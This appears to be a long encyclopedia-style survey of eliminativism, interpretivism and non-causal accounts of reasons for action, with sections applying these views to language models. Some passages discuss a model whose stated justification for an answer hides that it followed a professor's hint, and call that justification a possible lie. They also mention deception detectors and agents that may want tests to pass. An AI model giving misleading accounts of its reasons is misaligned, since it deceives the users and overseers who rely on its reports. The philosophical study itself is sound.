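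Stich later doubted that there is an answer to whether beliefs and desires exist. Nobody thinks Copernicus showed that there are no planets, though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them, but Lavoisier did show that there is no phlogiston. Stich looked for a principle that would separate these cases and concluded that any such principle faces fundamental difficulties. William Lycan would give up large parts of the everyday theory of belief and still say that beliefs exist. By that standard, it is hard to see why phlogiston doesn't exist too, in the form of oxygen. Without a principle, realists are no better placed than eliminativists to say whether a state that only partly fits our idea of a belief is one. Some cases are still clear. If brains contained nothing that carried information about Ben and affected what Ana did, she would have no beliefs about him by anyone's standard.

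### A network without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if neural networks of a certain kind are the right model of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They said it was too early to tell whether the networks were the right model.

They began with what common sense requires of beliefs. Beliefs have content, they help to cause behaviour and other beliefs, and they are functionally discrete. In practice, functional discreteness comes to two tests:

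- A person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- One belief can be at work on a particular occasion while another is idle. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. He knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both.

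The same goes for desires, as in Ana's case.

Many older models of memory meet both tests. In one common design, each stored proposition has its own node in a network of labelled links. A researcher can delete that node without disturbing the others and check whether a given search passed through it.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small neural network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences about animals, ten true and six false. It had sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it supposedly has, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Each middle unit multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and another number called a bias, and uses the total to compute a value that it passes to the output unit. The output unit does the same calculation with the four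 values it receives. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". A standard training procedure adjusted the weights and biases until every true sentence scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1.

The trained network stores the information that dogs have fur, since it answers that question correctly, but no part of the network stores only that information. The input units that code for dogs are also active for "Dogs have fleas", and all the sentences pass through the same four middle units. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about fur helped to produce its answer about fleas.

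They trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, the difference would be one extra point in the web. But the weights and biases of the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be picked out as the belief that fish have eggs.

They also argued that common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as psychologically alike in some respect. Countless networks could store that information, each with different weights, and to someone who builds networks they might have nothing in common. Functionalists can reply that this is multiple realization, in which the networks share a role even though their weights differ. To block this reply, Ramsey and colleagues stipulated that their networks are models of psychology itself, which compete with theories that mention beliefs, and not models of how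 the brain implements such a theory. One of the main disputes is whether a successful network would compete with such a theory or implement it.

### Replies to the network argument

Some critics objected that these were toy networks, which they doubted could learn thousands of facts or draw inferences. They also noted that people can learn one fact at a time, as Henry does when someone tells him where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues replied that Network A could at least generalise, since it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false without having trained on either sentence. They added that their conditional claim stands even if the networks are bad models of memory. That is true, but the conditional alone does not show that there are no beliefs. Human memory does seem to acquire facts one at a time, which counts against these particular networks as models of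 it.

Another reply is that the networks might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule this out and that finding such storage would seriously undermine their argument. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel argued in 1994 that sophisticated enough analysis can identify the pieces of stored information that affect a network's output.

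Others proposed looking for beliefs in the network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four middle units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own pattern of values, so perhaps that pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last and that people hold thousands of them at once. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, for example, but the network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and only while it processes a sentence.

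Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a further refinement, on which a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. The network is disposed to respond to "Dogs have fur" even when it is idle, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. The pattern would then be the belief in use. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last but denied that these are discrete. The same weights underlie all of them, so nothing corresponds to one being at work while another is idle.

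But Network A, unlike Clouseau, never combines two pieces of information to infer a third. It receives one sentence, computes one number and stops, so we should not expect to find one belief in it that is causally active and another that is not. A better test would intervene on the activations of a network that reasons in several steps, as realists imagine intervening on Ana's belief about Ben. Researchers can now attempt this with language models.

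Daniel Dennett and John Heil reject the requirement, arguing that common sense is committed to much less inner structure than Ramsey and colleagues suppose. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point by analogy. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Similarly, folk psychology may be true even if nothing in a network vindicates it.

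Realists can't easily give up functional discreteness. Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from the possibility that Ana has two reasons for leaving and acts on only one. Anyone who gives up functional discreteness needs another account of what makes it true that she acts on one reason and not the other. Interpretivists and non-causalists offer such accounts, but a realist of Fodor's kind can't use them and has to hope that the brain passes the tests.

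### The charge of self-refutation

C. D. Broad complained in 1925 that a view of this kind contradicts itself, and Lynne Rudder Baker and others later developed the charge. Eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs, but nobody can assert something without believing it. So anyone who asserts eliminativism has at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself. Asserting it is a problem only if assertion requires belief, and that is the sort of folk-psychological claim that eliminativists reject. Churchland used a parallel that he credited to Patricia Churchland, in which an imagined seventeenth-century philosopher thinks that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. He tells a sceptic that, if there is no vital spirit, the sceptic must be dead and his noises meaningless. The sceptic should answer that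 life doesn't depend on vital spirit, and an eliminativist can likewise answer that assertion doesn't depend on belief.

Both objectors assume what their opponent denies. But biologists can now explain what being alive involves without mentioning a vital spirit, whereas eliminativists still have to explain what asserting something involves without mentioning belief. Parent (2022) sketches one account in *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*. A person "upholds" a sentence if she is disposed to utter it in the conditions that explain why people go on using it. When she utters it in those conditions, the sentence becomes available for further processing, much as a line of code does in a computer. The account does not mention what the sentence means.

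Paul Boghossian's version of the charge is harder to answer. He argued that the reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences. If no sentence has content, no sentence is true or false, including the eliminativist's claim that folk psychology is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that Boghossian assumes a theory of truth that many eliminativists reject. Parent's eliminativist, for example, thinks that calling a sentence true is just another way of affirming it. Devitt and Rey concede that explaining language on such terms would be very difficult, which they think makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

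### The argument from introspection

To many people, the obvious objection to eliminativism is that they can tell they have beliefs. Lycan wrote in 2019 that "We know there are propositional attitudes because we introspect them in ourselves". The usual model is Descartes, who could doubt that there was a fire in front of him, but to whom it still seemed that he was sitting beside one. Because this seeming represents something as being so, the argument goes, at least one mental state has content.

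Churchland thought that people learn to describe their inner states using whatever theory they grew up with. Ancient astronomers felt sure that they could see the heavens turn, and Ana's certainty that she wants to avoid Ben might be no better founded. Parent, who is agnostic about eliminativism, adds that the argument begs the question, because an eliminativist will not grant that there are any seemings in the required sense. The eliminativist need only grant that the person by the fire has sensations that dispose him to say "It seems to me that I am sitting by the fire".

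Parent also explains how people could be so confident and still be wrong. Someone looking at a fire enters a state that disposes her to say "I am sitting by the fire". Learning English has also trained her to respond to such a state by saying "It appears to me that I am sitting by the fire". Her brain registers the state much as a metal detector registers metal, without representing it as anything. She thinks she is reporting an inner appearance, but she is responding only to a readiness to speak. Universal agreement about when to use the words doesn't make such reports true. If the ancient Greeks had all agreed that "Zeus is near" is true whenever there is thunder, they would still have been wrong.

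A functionalist might accept this account and say that Parent has described what an appearance is. The state arises when a fire is in view and affects what the person says and infers, which is much of what we expect of an appearance. Parent answers that an appearance can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas a disposition is only triggered or not, but he does not defend this at length. So the argument from introspection does not refute eliminativism, but the reply to that argument depends on what it takes for an inner state to have content, which is disputed.

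### Beliefs and conscious experience

Someone can deny that beliefs exist without denying that conscious experiences exist. Alex Rosenberg, a present-day eliminativist, rejects all mental content but accepts that people have sensations. He would agree that Ana felt heavy and uneasy when Ben came in, but deny that she wanted to avoid him.

Other philosophers accept that there are beliefs but deny that there are experiences, or at least experiences as we usually think of them. Dennett argued that the everyday concept of pain is defective because it implies that people can't be wrong about being in pain and that pain is always awful. Some patients on morphine report severe pain that they do not find unpleasant, so these cannot both be true. Keith Frankish defends illusionism, the view that introspection misrepresents our inner states as having a special felt quality that nothing has. John Searle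 objected to such views on the grounds that, with consciousness, the appearance is the reality.

The two denials are hard to combine. Frankish explains the illusion of consciousness by saying that introspection misrepresents something, and only a state with content can misrepresent. Rosenberg denies that any state has content, so he treats an illusion as a state that merely causes people to say and do certain things.

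### Where eliminativists stand now

Rosenberg still defends the sweeping version of eliminativism, but Stich no longer does. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers have reached related conclusions from research on how animals and people interact with their surroundings. Anthony Chemero argues that we can explain such behaviour without any inner representations, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny content to most of the inner states that others treat as representations. Critics reply that these accounts work best for activities like moving around, and will struggle with planning, which involves dealing with things that are absent. If Ana leaves because Ben might come over later, for example, she is responding to a visit that hasn't happened.

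A more moderate programme starts from brain research. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, writes that everyday mental categories are unlikely to match how functions are divided in the brain, and that researchers are developing new sets of categories to replace them. One possible response is a new form of eliminativism. John Bickle and Patricia Churchland have noted that scientists often keep part of an old theory and rework the rest. If neuroscientists did this with everyday psychology, they might find that what we call Ana's desire to avoid Ben is several states, some of which made her leave while others only affected what she said about leaving.

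## Interpretivism: beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour

According to interpretivism, Ana wants to avoid Ben if ascribing that desire to her best predicts the pattern of her behaviour over months of parties and dinners. An interpretivist would say she had the desire even if it turned out to be several different states of her brain.

### Ryle's dispositions

The view owes much to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle denied that words like "vain" and "believes" name hidden events that set the body moving. Someone who calls a glass brittle is saying that it would shatter if struck, not reporting an event inside it. In the same way, Ryle thought, a man who boasts from vanity is the sort of man who boasts when he sees a chance to win admiration. He need not first feel a pang of vanity that makes him speak.

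What a belief leads people to do depends on what they want, so Robert Stalnaker, like Lewis, defined belief and desire together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his formula. Roughly, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. But many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Ana's leaving fits a wish to avoid Ben and a belief that he is in the room, but also a wish to meet him and a belief that he is waiting outside.

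### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett narrowed the choice by asking which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we predict from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built or evolved to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, even if we don't know how it works.

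From the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent. We give it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Ana had a clear view of Ben coming in, so we shouldn't suppose she thinks he is outside. We then predict that the agent will do whatever is rational given its beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of a dehydrated animal near water. We expect it to go and drink, unless it has also seen a predator there, though we can't say how fast it will move or by what route.

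A chess computer shows why the intentional stance is useful for machines. Its opponent can't trace the currents in its circuits. She knows it was built to play chess, so she can expect a legal move, and probably a good one, but she can't tell which. If she attacks its queen and leaves the queen one safe square, she can predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to keep its queen and sees the threat. Dennett once heard a programmer say that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, although it wasn't written anywhere in the program's code.

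A thermostat is a borderline case. We can predict everything it does from the design stance, although we could also say that it wants to maintain a certain state and acts when it believes the state is wrong. Dennett advised against using the intentional stance when another would serve as well, and against ascribing more specific beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat would behave the same way if someone wired it to a fish tank, so we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms.

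For Dennett, a true believer is a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The word "voluminously" excludes trivial successes. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and predict that it won't move, but we already knew it wouldn't.

This criterion seems to make beliefs depend on who is doing the predicting. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body and so didn't need to ascribe beliefs. He replied that they would still be missing something. They could predict that Ana would leave when she saw Ben, but they wouldn't notice that a text message saying Ben was on his way would have had the same effect, despite reaching her brain by a different physical route.

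### When a pattern is real

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that the Martians would miss patterns that are real. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. The shorter description may contain some errors, as long as its user can tolerate them.

Suppose Ana's friend has the guest lists for 128 parties, which show when Ben came, and a record of whether Ana left each party early. The record takes 128 bits, one yes or no for each party. The friend notices that Ana tends to leave early when Ben comes and to stay when he doesn't. Stating this as a rule takes, say, 40 bits, and the rule is right about all but six parties. If the friend can tolerate being wrong about 5% of the time, she can keep the rule instead of the record.

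If she wants to be right every time, she can add a list of exceptions. It takes 7 bits to pick out one party from 128, because 2⁷ = 128, and another 7 to say how many exceptions there are:

> rule + number of exceptions + list of exceptions = 40 + 7 + (6 × 7) = 89 bits

This is still shorter than the record. If Ana had decided by tossing a coin, the rule would fail about 64 times. Correcting it would take 40 + 7 + (64 × 7) = 495 bits, and it is very unlikely that any other rule would do much better than the plain record.

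A more complicated rule might say that Ana stays on the host's birthday even if Ben comes. If this rule took 60 bits and had only two exceptions, the corrected description would take 81 bits. Someone in a hurry might still prefer the simpler rule. Dennett thought that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

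This affects what interpretivists can say about Ana's two reasons. Suppose she usually stays when she is tired and Ben is away. That is evidence that she left because of Ben, but people sometimes act on unusual motives, so an interpretivist also has to consider how she was disposed to behave that evening. Perhaps she would have taken her coat off again if Ben had left. If nothing in her dispositions favours either reason, an interpretivist may say there is no fact about which one she acted on. A realist would say that one desire might still have caused her to leave while the other did nothing, even if no observer could tell.

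### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Critics pose a dilemma. If the pattern in Ana's behaviour caused her to leave, interpretivism seems to have turned into realism. If it didn't, then "she left because she wanted to avoid Ben" merely summarises her behaviour, including her leaving.

Interpretivists can answer the charge of circularity. Ana's friend could leave that evening out of the record and predict it from the other 127. Unlike a summary, a disposition also covers evenings that never happened. For example, saying that Ana wanted to avoid Ben implies that she would have stayed if he had been ill.

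Ryle accepted that a disposition isn't a cause. When a stone breaks a window, the stone's impact is the cause, and the brittleness of the glass explains why the impact had that effect. Similarly, the sight of Ben made Ana move, and her wish to avoid him explains why it did.

Davidson combined interpretivism with his view that reasons are causes. He thought that the causes are particular events in the brain, and that the best interpretation of everything a person says and does determines which beliefs and desires we can correctly describe those events as. On this view, Ana's desire can be a cause, but it remains open whether its content matters.

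Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A van may topple on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high. The centre of gravity isn't a part of the van and may lie in empty air, but the driver can lower it to keep the van upright. In the same way, someone can keep Ana at the party by changing what she believes, perhaps by telling her that the man at the door is Ben's brother. If a cause is whatever makes this sort of difference, patterns can be causes. A critic will say that the driver really moves the boxes inside the van, and that their positions, not the centre of gravity, keep it upright. This objection is an instance of a general problem about higher-level causes.

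The dilemma depends on the assumption that a cause of behaviour must be a separate part of the agent. Dennett, as a "mild realist", rejects that assumption. He can agree with Fodor that Ana's desire made her leave, but he doesn't expect a separate state of her brain to correspond to that desire.

### The lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could pass any hour-long conversation test. Its builders have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When an examiner types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The examiner could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs to it, just as she could with a person. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and most people would add that it believes nothing. If they are right, something can behave as if it has beliefs without having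 any.

Nobody could build the machine. If the examiner had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett emphasised that anything that could converse so well would therefore have to be doing something cleverer than looking up replies. That makes conversation good evidence of belief. But Block's argument was about what it is to have a mind, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

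An interpretivist could reply that the machine has beliefs, because its behaviour contains the right pattern, and that our intuitions about a list larger than the planet are unreliable. Another reply is that the beliefs belong to the people who wrote the list, as the thoughts in a letter belong to its writer. This is plausible, but it makes belief depend on how the behaviour came about as well as on the behaviour itself.

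A third reply adds that a believer must produce its behaviour from something much shorter than a list of that behaviour, so that the system itself uses the pattern that observers see. This seems the best of the replies, though it gives up the claim that only behaviour matters. The condition is much weaker than Fodor's because it doesn't require sentences in the head or a separate state for each belief.

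Sceptics about language models make a related objection, that the models have merely memorised answers. A model of the kind Frankish discusses occupies hundreds of gigabytes, which is far too small for Block's list, but it could still rely on a great deal of memorised text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite two experiments as evidence against the objection. In one, a network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right and did badly on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it could do the new ones too. In the other, researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the Othello games they trained a network on, and the network did equally well in games that began with that move. Both networks had learned something more general than a list. The experiments don't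 show how much of a chatbot's conversation comes from memory.

### Deep and shallow theories

Frankish calls Fodor's kind of theory deep and Dennett's shallow. A deep theory identifies beliefs and desires with internal states, whereas a shallow one treats them as dispositions of the whole system, like conscientiousness. The dispositions must have some physical basis, but a shallow theory doesn't include an account of it.

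Frankish thinks that everyday talk about beliefs is mostly shallow, because we use it to understand and predict people without assuming anything about how their brains work. But we also speak of beliefs as things that occur to us and that we can acquire or forget one at a time. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Basic beliefs are shallow dispositions, which other animals also have. What he calls superbeliefs require language. A superbelief is a commitment to use a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. For example, someone who has accepted that she should avoid a certain additive, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will conclude that she shouldn't eat the crackers. People also have superdesires, which are commitments to treat certain outcomes as goals.

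The distinction offers an answer to the argument that a network without separate beliefs has no beliefs at all. Inspector Clouseau can go through what he knows about the hotel without thinking about the train because he is reasoning in words, but his basic beliefs need not be separable in this way.

### Frankish on what language models do

Frankish adopts a shallow theory of language models partly to give them the benefit of the doubt. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan wanting to see where he married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these replies without ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By the same standard, it has millions of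 other beliefs. In another trial it answered Paris, and Frankish accepts that such lapses limit how far the intentional stance works.

When we take the intentional stance, we assign desires according to needs, and Frankish thinks a language model has no needs. It doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and it gains nothing by informing or warning anyone. But to treat its replies as actions, we must assign it some desire.

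Frankish compares a language model to a chess computer. The simplest desire we can attribute to a chess computer is the desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for the thrill of winning. He suggests that a language model, similarly, wants to play the "chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, the model has a great many beliefs but only one basic desire, and all its other desires are for means to satisfy that one. It also performs only one type of intentional action, making a move in the game, so it does not assert, advise or apologise.

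We might say the same of people if their words were our only evidence. But Ana says she is tired and then goes home to bed, and to make sense of both we have to attribute desires to her that have nothing to do with conversation.

Frankish applies different standards to beliefs and desires. He ascribes beliefs to the model because this predicts its replies, but he rules out a desire to help the user because the model has no needs. He would answer that the desire to play the chat game predicts everything that a desire to help would. That is plausible for a chatbot that only converses, but less so for a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. Coding agents have some of the non-linguistic behaviour that, on his own account, justifies ascribing more desires to people.

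### What a shallow view implies for stated reasons

On Frankish's account, the model in the hint case answered B because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that B was a good move. It then wrote a justification because that was a good move when someone asked for one. The model isn't asserting anything, so the justification is neither a sincere report nor a lie.

The considerations in the justification could still be the model's reasons indirectly. Frankish says that the model thought "Berdychiv" was a good move because it believed that Balzac was married there. Similarly, it might have thought that B was a good move because of the considerations it lists, or because the professor favoured B. To decide between these, an interpretivist would look at what the model does on other occasions. If the question stays the same but the model's answer changes from B to C whenever the professor's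 preference does, the best interpretation is that it relies on the professor. Researchers can discover this without looking inside the network.

But they have less to go on than Ana's friend does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are often unsure both what it believes and what it wants. If the model only converses, we also have no other actions to compare with its words. Ana's friend would doubt that she was tired if he saw her dancing somewhere else at midnight, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement expresses its belief.

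In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that models lack. If they are right, a justification that a model gives is neither true nor false.

### What other interpretivists say a chatbot wants

In Goldstein and Levinstein's version of interpretivism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. This definition doesn't tie desires to needs. They think that a model can act in enough ways by producing text to have beliefs and desires, since a person who could only type would still have them. Coding agents provide further evidence that models have beliefs and desires, because they divide a task into steps, test their work and try again when a plan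 fails. But the user sets the agent's goal, each session may start without memory of the last, and training may leave a mix of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. One response is that each session creates a new agent with its own goals, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. If so, rerunning a question tests a different agent from the one that first answered, though probably a similar one. Another response is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the variation, and that models sometimes say things they don't believe. The false justification for B could then be a lie, which Frankish's account rules out.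 They leave the question open.

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose a more explicit test, which *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) summarises. A system has the beliefs and desires attributed to it by whichever theory scores best on a combination of accuracy, precision and ease of use. By this test, Frankish's single desire has to be compared with other hypotheses. "It wants to play the chat game" is simple, but "it wants these tests to pass" may be much more informative about what a coding agent will do next.

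Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a different kind of evidence, which is that models sometimes make up new names for new things. If a model were like a library, its words would get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, but none of them could have given a new name its meaning. The model's own beliefs and intentions would explain that meaning, and interpretivists can accept this explanation without claiming that the model is conscious or intelligent.

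It can also be unclear whose beliefs and desires the pattern reveals. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model continuing a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for. The model must track what David wants to continue the story well, but nobody would conclude that the model wants the job. On one view, the helpful assistant that a chatbot presents is also a character. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects to ascribing goals to models on the grounds that they have no single identity and can play many parts, like a skilled actor. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that actors are agents, so the comparison seems to assume that somebody is playing the part. He prefers to say that models may have beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

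If the assistant is a character, its justification for B might be true of it, just as a character's words in a novel can be true of that character. The text portrays the assistant as choosing B because of the subject matter, even if the network produced the letter B because of the hint.

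## Non-causal accounts: giving a reason is not naming a cause

Non-causalists agree that Ana may have left because she wanted to avoid Ben, but they deny that this "because" means what it does in "the window broke because a stone hit it". Most philosophers now side with Davidson, but Kietzmann (2022) notes that Scott Sehon and Jonathan Dancy have developed non-causal accounts, and that a new generation has taken up Elizabeth Anscombe's work since her book came back into print in 2000.

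### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. On her view, calling an action intentional doesn't mean that some extra feature, such as an inner event, accompanied it.

"Reason for acting" is no clearer than "intentional", so Anscombe looked at answers that reject the question "Why?" If the hosts ask Ana why she woke the baby, she can reject the question by saying she didn't know she was doing it. She could also reject it if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* also mentions someone who knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it, as Ana might notice that she is tapping her foot. "For no particular reason" doesn't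 reject the question. Someone who says this about her doodling accepts that she could have had a reason, so the doodling is intentional.

Some answers name a cause without giving a reason, such as "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." Anscombe called this kind of cause a mental cause, and she held that a motive "is not a cause at all". A man who says "I killed him because he killed my brother" also mentions an earlier event, but he sees that event as a harm and the killing as a harm done in return. Someone who knocks over a cup because a noise startled him doesn't think of the noise that way. Anscombe admitted that the distinction between reasons and mental causes isn't always sharp. Someone who puts a thing down "because he told me to" might be obeying an order or just reacting to a shout.

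In her main example, a man is working a pump handle. Why is he moving his arm up and down? He is pumping water. Why is he pumping? He is filling the tank of a house. Why is he filling it? He is poisoning the people who live there with contaminated water. Each answer describes the same action more broadly, and none mentions an earlier event. Everyday explanations often work like this. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* notes that "I'm making a quick exit" explains what someone is doing without mentioning any mental state.

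Ana's action, however, fits two series of this kind. She was putting on her coat, leaving the party, going home and getting some rest. She was also putting on her coat, leaving the party and getting away from Ben. We can't tell from the order of the descriptions which series gives her reason.

### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe thought that people know their own intentional actions without observation. Ana doesn't find out that she is leaving by watching her feet. Anscombe compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. The agent's knowledge of what she is doing,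 which Anscombe called practical knowledge, is like the shopper's list.

She also called it "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that she meant a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than an event that brings it about. For example, when Ana hands money to a taxi driver, she is paying him rather than giving him a present partly because that is how she understands what she is doing.

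Davidson offered a counterexample to Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing when they act intentionally. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, and he doesn't know whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he knew what he was trying to do, but that is a weaker claim than hers.

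Even if Anscombe is right about this kind of knowledge, it doesn't follow that reasons aren't causes. She accepted that people can know some causes without observation, such as what made them jump. So Ana could know without observation why she left, even if her reason caused her to leave.

### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden gave a more direct argument in *Free Action*. He held that the connection between a desire and an action is "a logical connection, not causal", because nobody can grasp what a desire is without the concept of an action. In outline:

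1. A cause and its effect are distinct things, so the relation between them is contingent. This is Hume's principle.
2. We can't say which desire Ana has without mentioning what she wants to do.
3. So the relation between her desire to leave and her leaving is not contingent.
4. So her desire did not cause her to leave.

The first premise is plausible for ordinary causes. We can describe a spark without mentioning the fire it starts, and only experience tells us that sparks start fires. But if we describe Ana's desire without saying what she wants, we are left with an inner tension or unease, which might be a desire for anything. In *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, Sayre-McCord (2014) points out that philosophers have also concluded from the same connection that explaining actions is fundamentally different from explaining nature.

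Davidson replied that logical relations hold between descriptions, whereas causal relations hold between events, however we describe them. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so "the sun caused the sunburn" is true by definition. But the sun still burned the skin, and a doctor could describe the burn without mentioning the sun. Similarly, "her desire to leave" describes a state of Ana's by reference to leaving, but the state may have another description, perhaps in terms of nerve cells, that doesn't mention leaving.

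The reply exposes a mistake in the argument, which Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, traces to Melden and others. They assumed that if a cause and its effect must be distinct, their descriptions must be independent too. Ana's desire and her leaving are distinct in the way causation requires, because she could spend all evening wanting to leave and still stay. Her desire is logically connected to the kind of action that would satisfy it, not to her particular act of leaving at eleven o'clock. According to *Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* (2020), the argument has fallen into disrepute. It deserves this as a proof that reasons can't be causes.

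But Davidson's reply shows only that reasons could be causes. It also assumes that there is a particular state or event in Ana that could be described in another way. Someone who thinks that desires are patterns in behaviour will deny this. As Moya points out, Davidson's reply leaves open whether what Ana wanted had any effect on what she did.

### Purposes, contexts and considerations

Non-causalists still have to answer Davidson's challenge to explain what makes one of Ana's two reasons the one she acted on. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, describes it as a demand to connect an agent's reasons to what she does, not only to what she ought to do.

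Sehon answers that reason explanations are teleological, meaning that they state the goal at which behaviour was directed. If Ana left in order to get away from Ben, rather than to rest, then her reason was to avoid him. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* discusses an earlier account of this kind by George Wilson and notes that Davidson could accept much of it. He would add only that someone acts "in order to" do something when her desires and beliefs cause her action in the right way.

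Sehon therefore has to show that "in order to" isn't causal. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon argues that if everyday explanations of action were causal, we could reduce them to physical science, which he thinks we can't. Stoutland objects that explanations can be causal without being causal in the way physical explanations are. If Stoutland is right, everyday explanations could be both causal and irreducible. Sehon also thinks the irreducibility of everyday explanations makes their success a mystery, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for someone defending them.

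Julia Tanney, who follows Ryle, argues that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context in which it makes sense. Someone who doesn't know chess may wonder why a player has given away her queen. The explanation is that if her opponent takes the queen, she can force checkmate. To understand this, the observer needs to learn more about the game, not about events in the player's brain. When two reasons both seem to fit, Tanney would look at more of the context. If Ana had been just as tired at the last three parties and had stayed until the end, tiredness no longer makes much sense as her reason for leaving this one at eleven.

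This is how people usually settle such questions. But Ana might never have been to a party before, and everything we could find out about that evening might fit both reasons equally well. Tanney, like an interpretivist, would then have to say either that some further detail would settle the matter or that nothing does.

Dancy holds that Ana's reason for leaving was that Ben had arrived, not her belief that he had. His main argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts from the premise that people sometimes act for good reasons, as when someone takes an umbrella because it is raining. A motivating reason must therefore be the sort of thing that can count in favour of an action. The rain can do that but a mental state can't, so if our motivating reasons were mental states, we could never act for a good reason. A defender of mental states can answer that acting for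 a good reason only requires a belief whose content is a good reason.

Dancy accepts that Ana wouldn't have left if she hadn't believed that Ben was there, and he calls her belief an enabling condition. She also couldn't have left if the door had been locked, but nobody would give the unlocked door as her reason for leaving.

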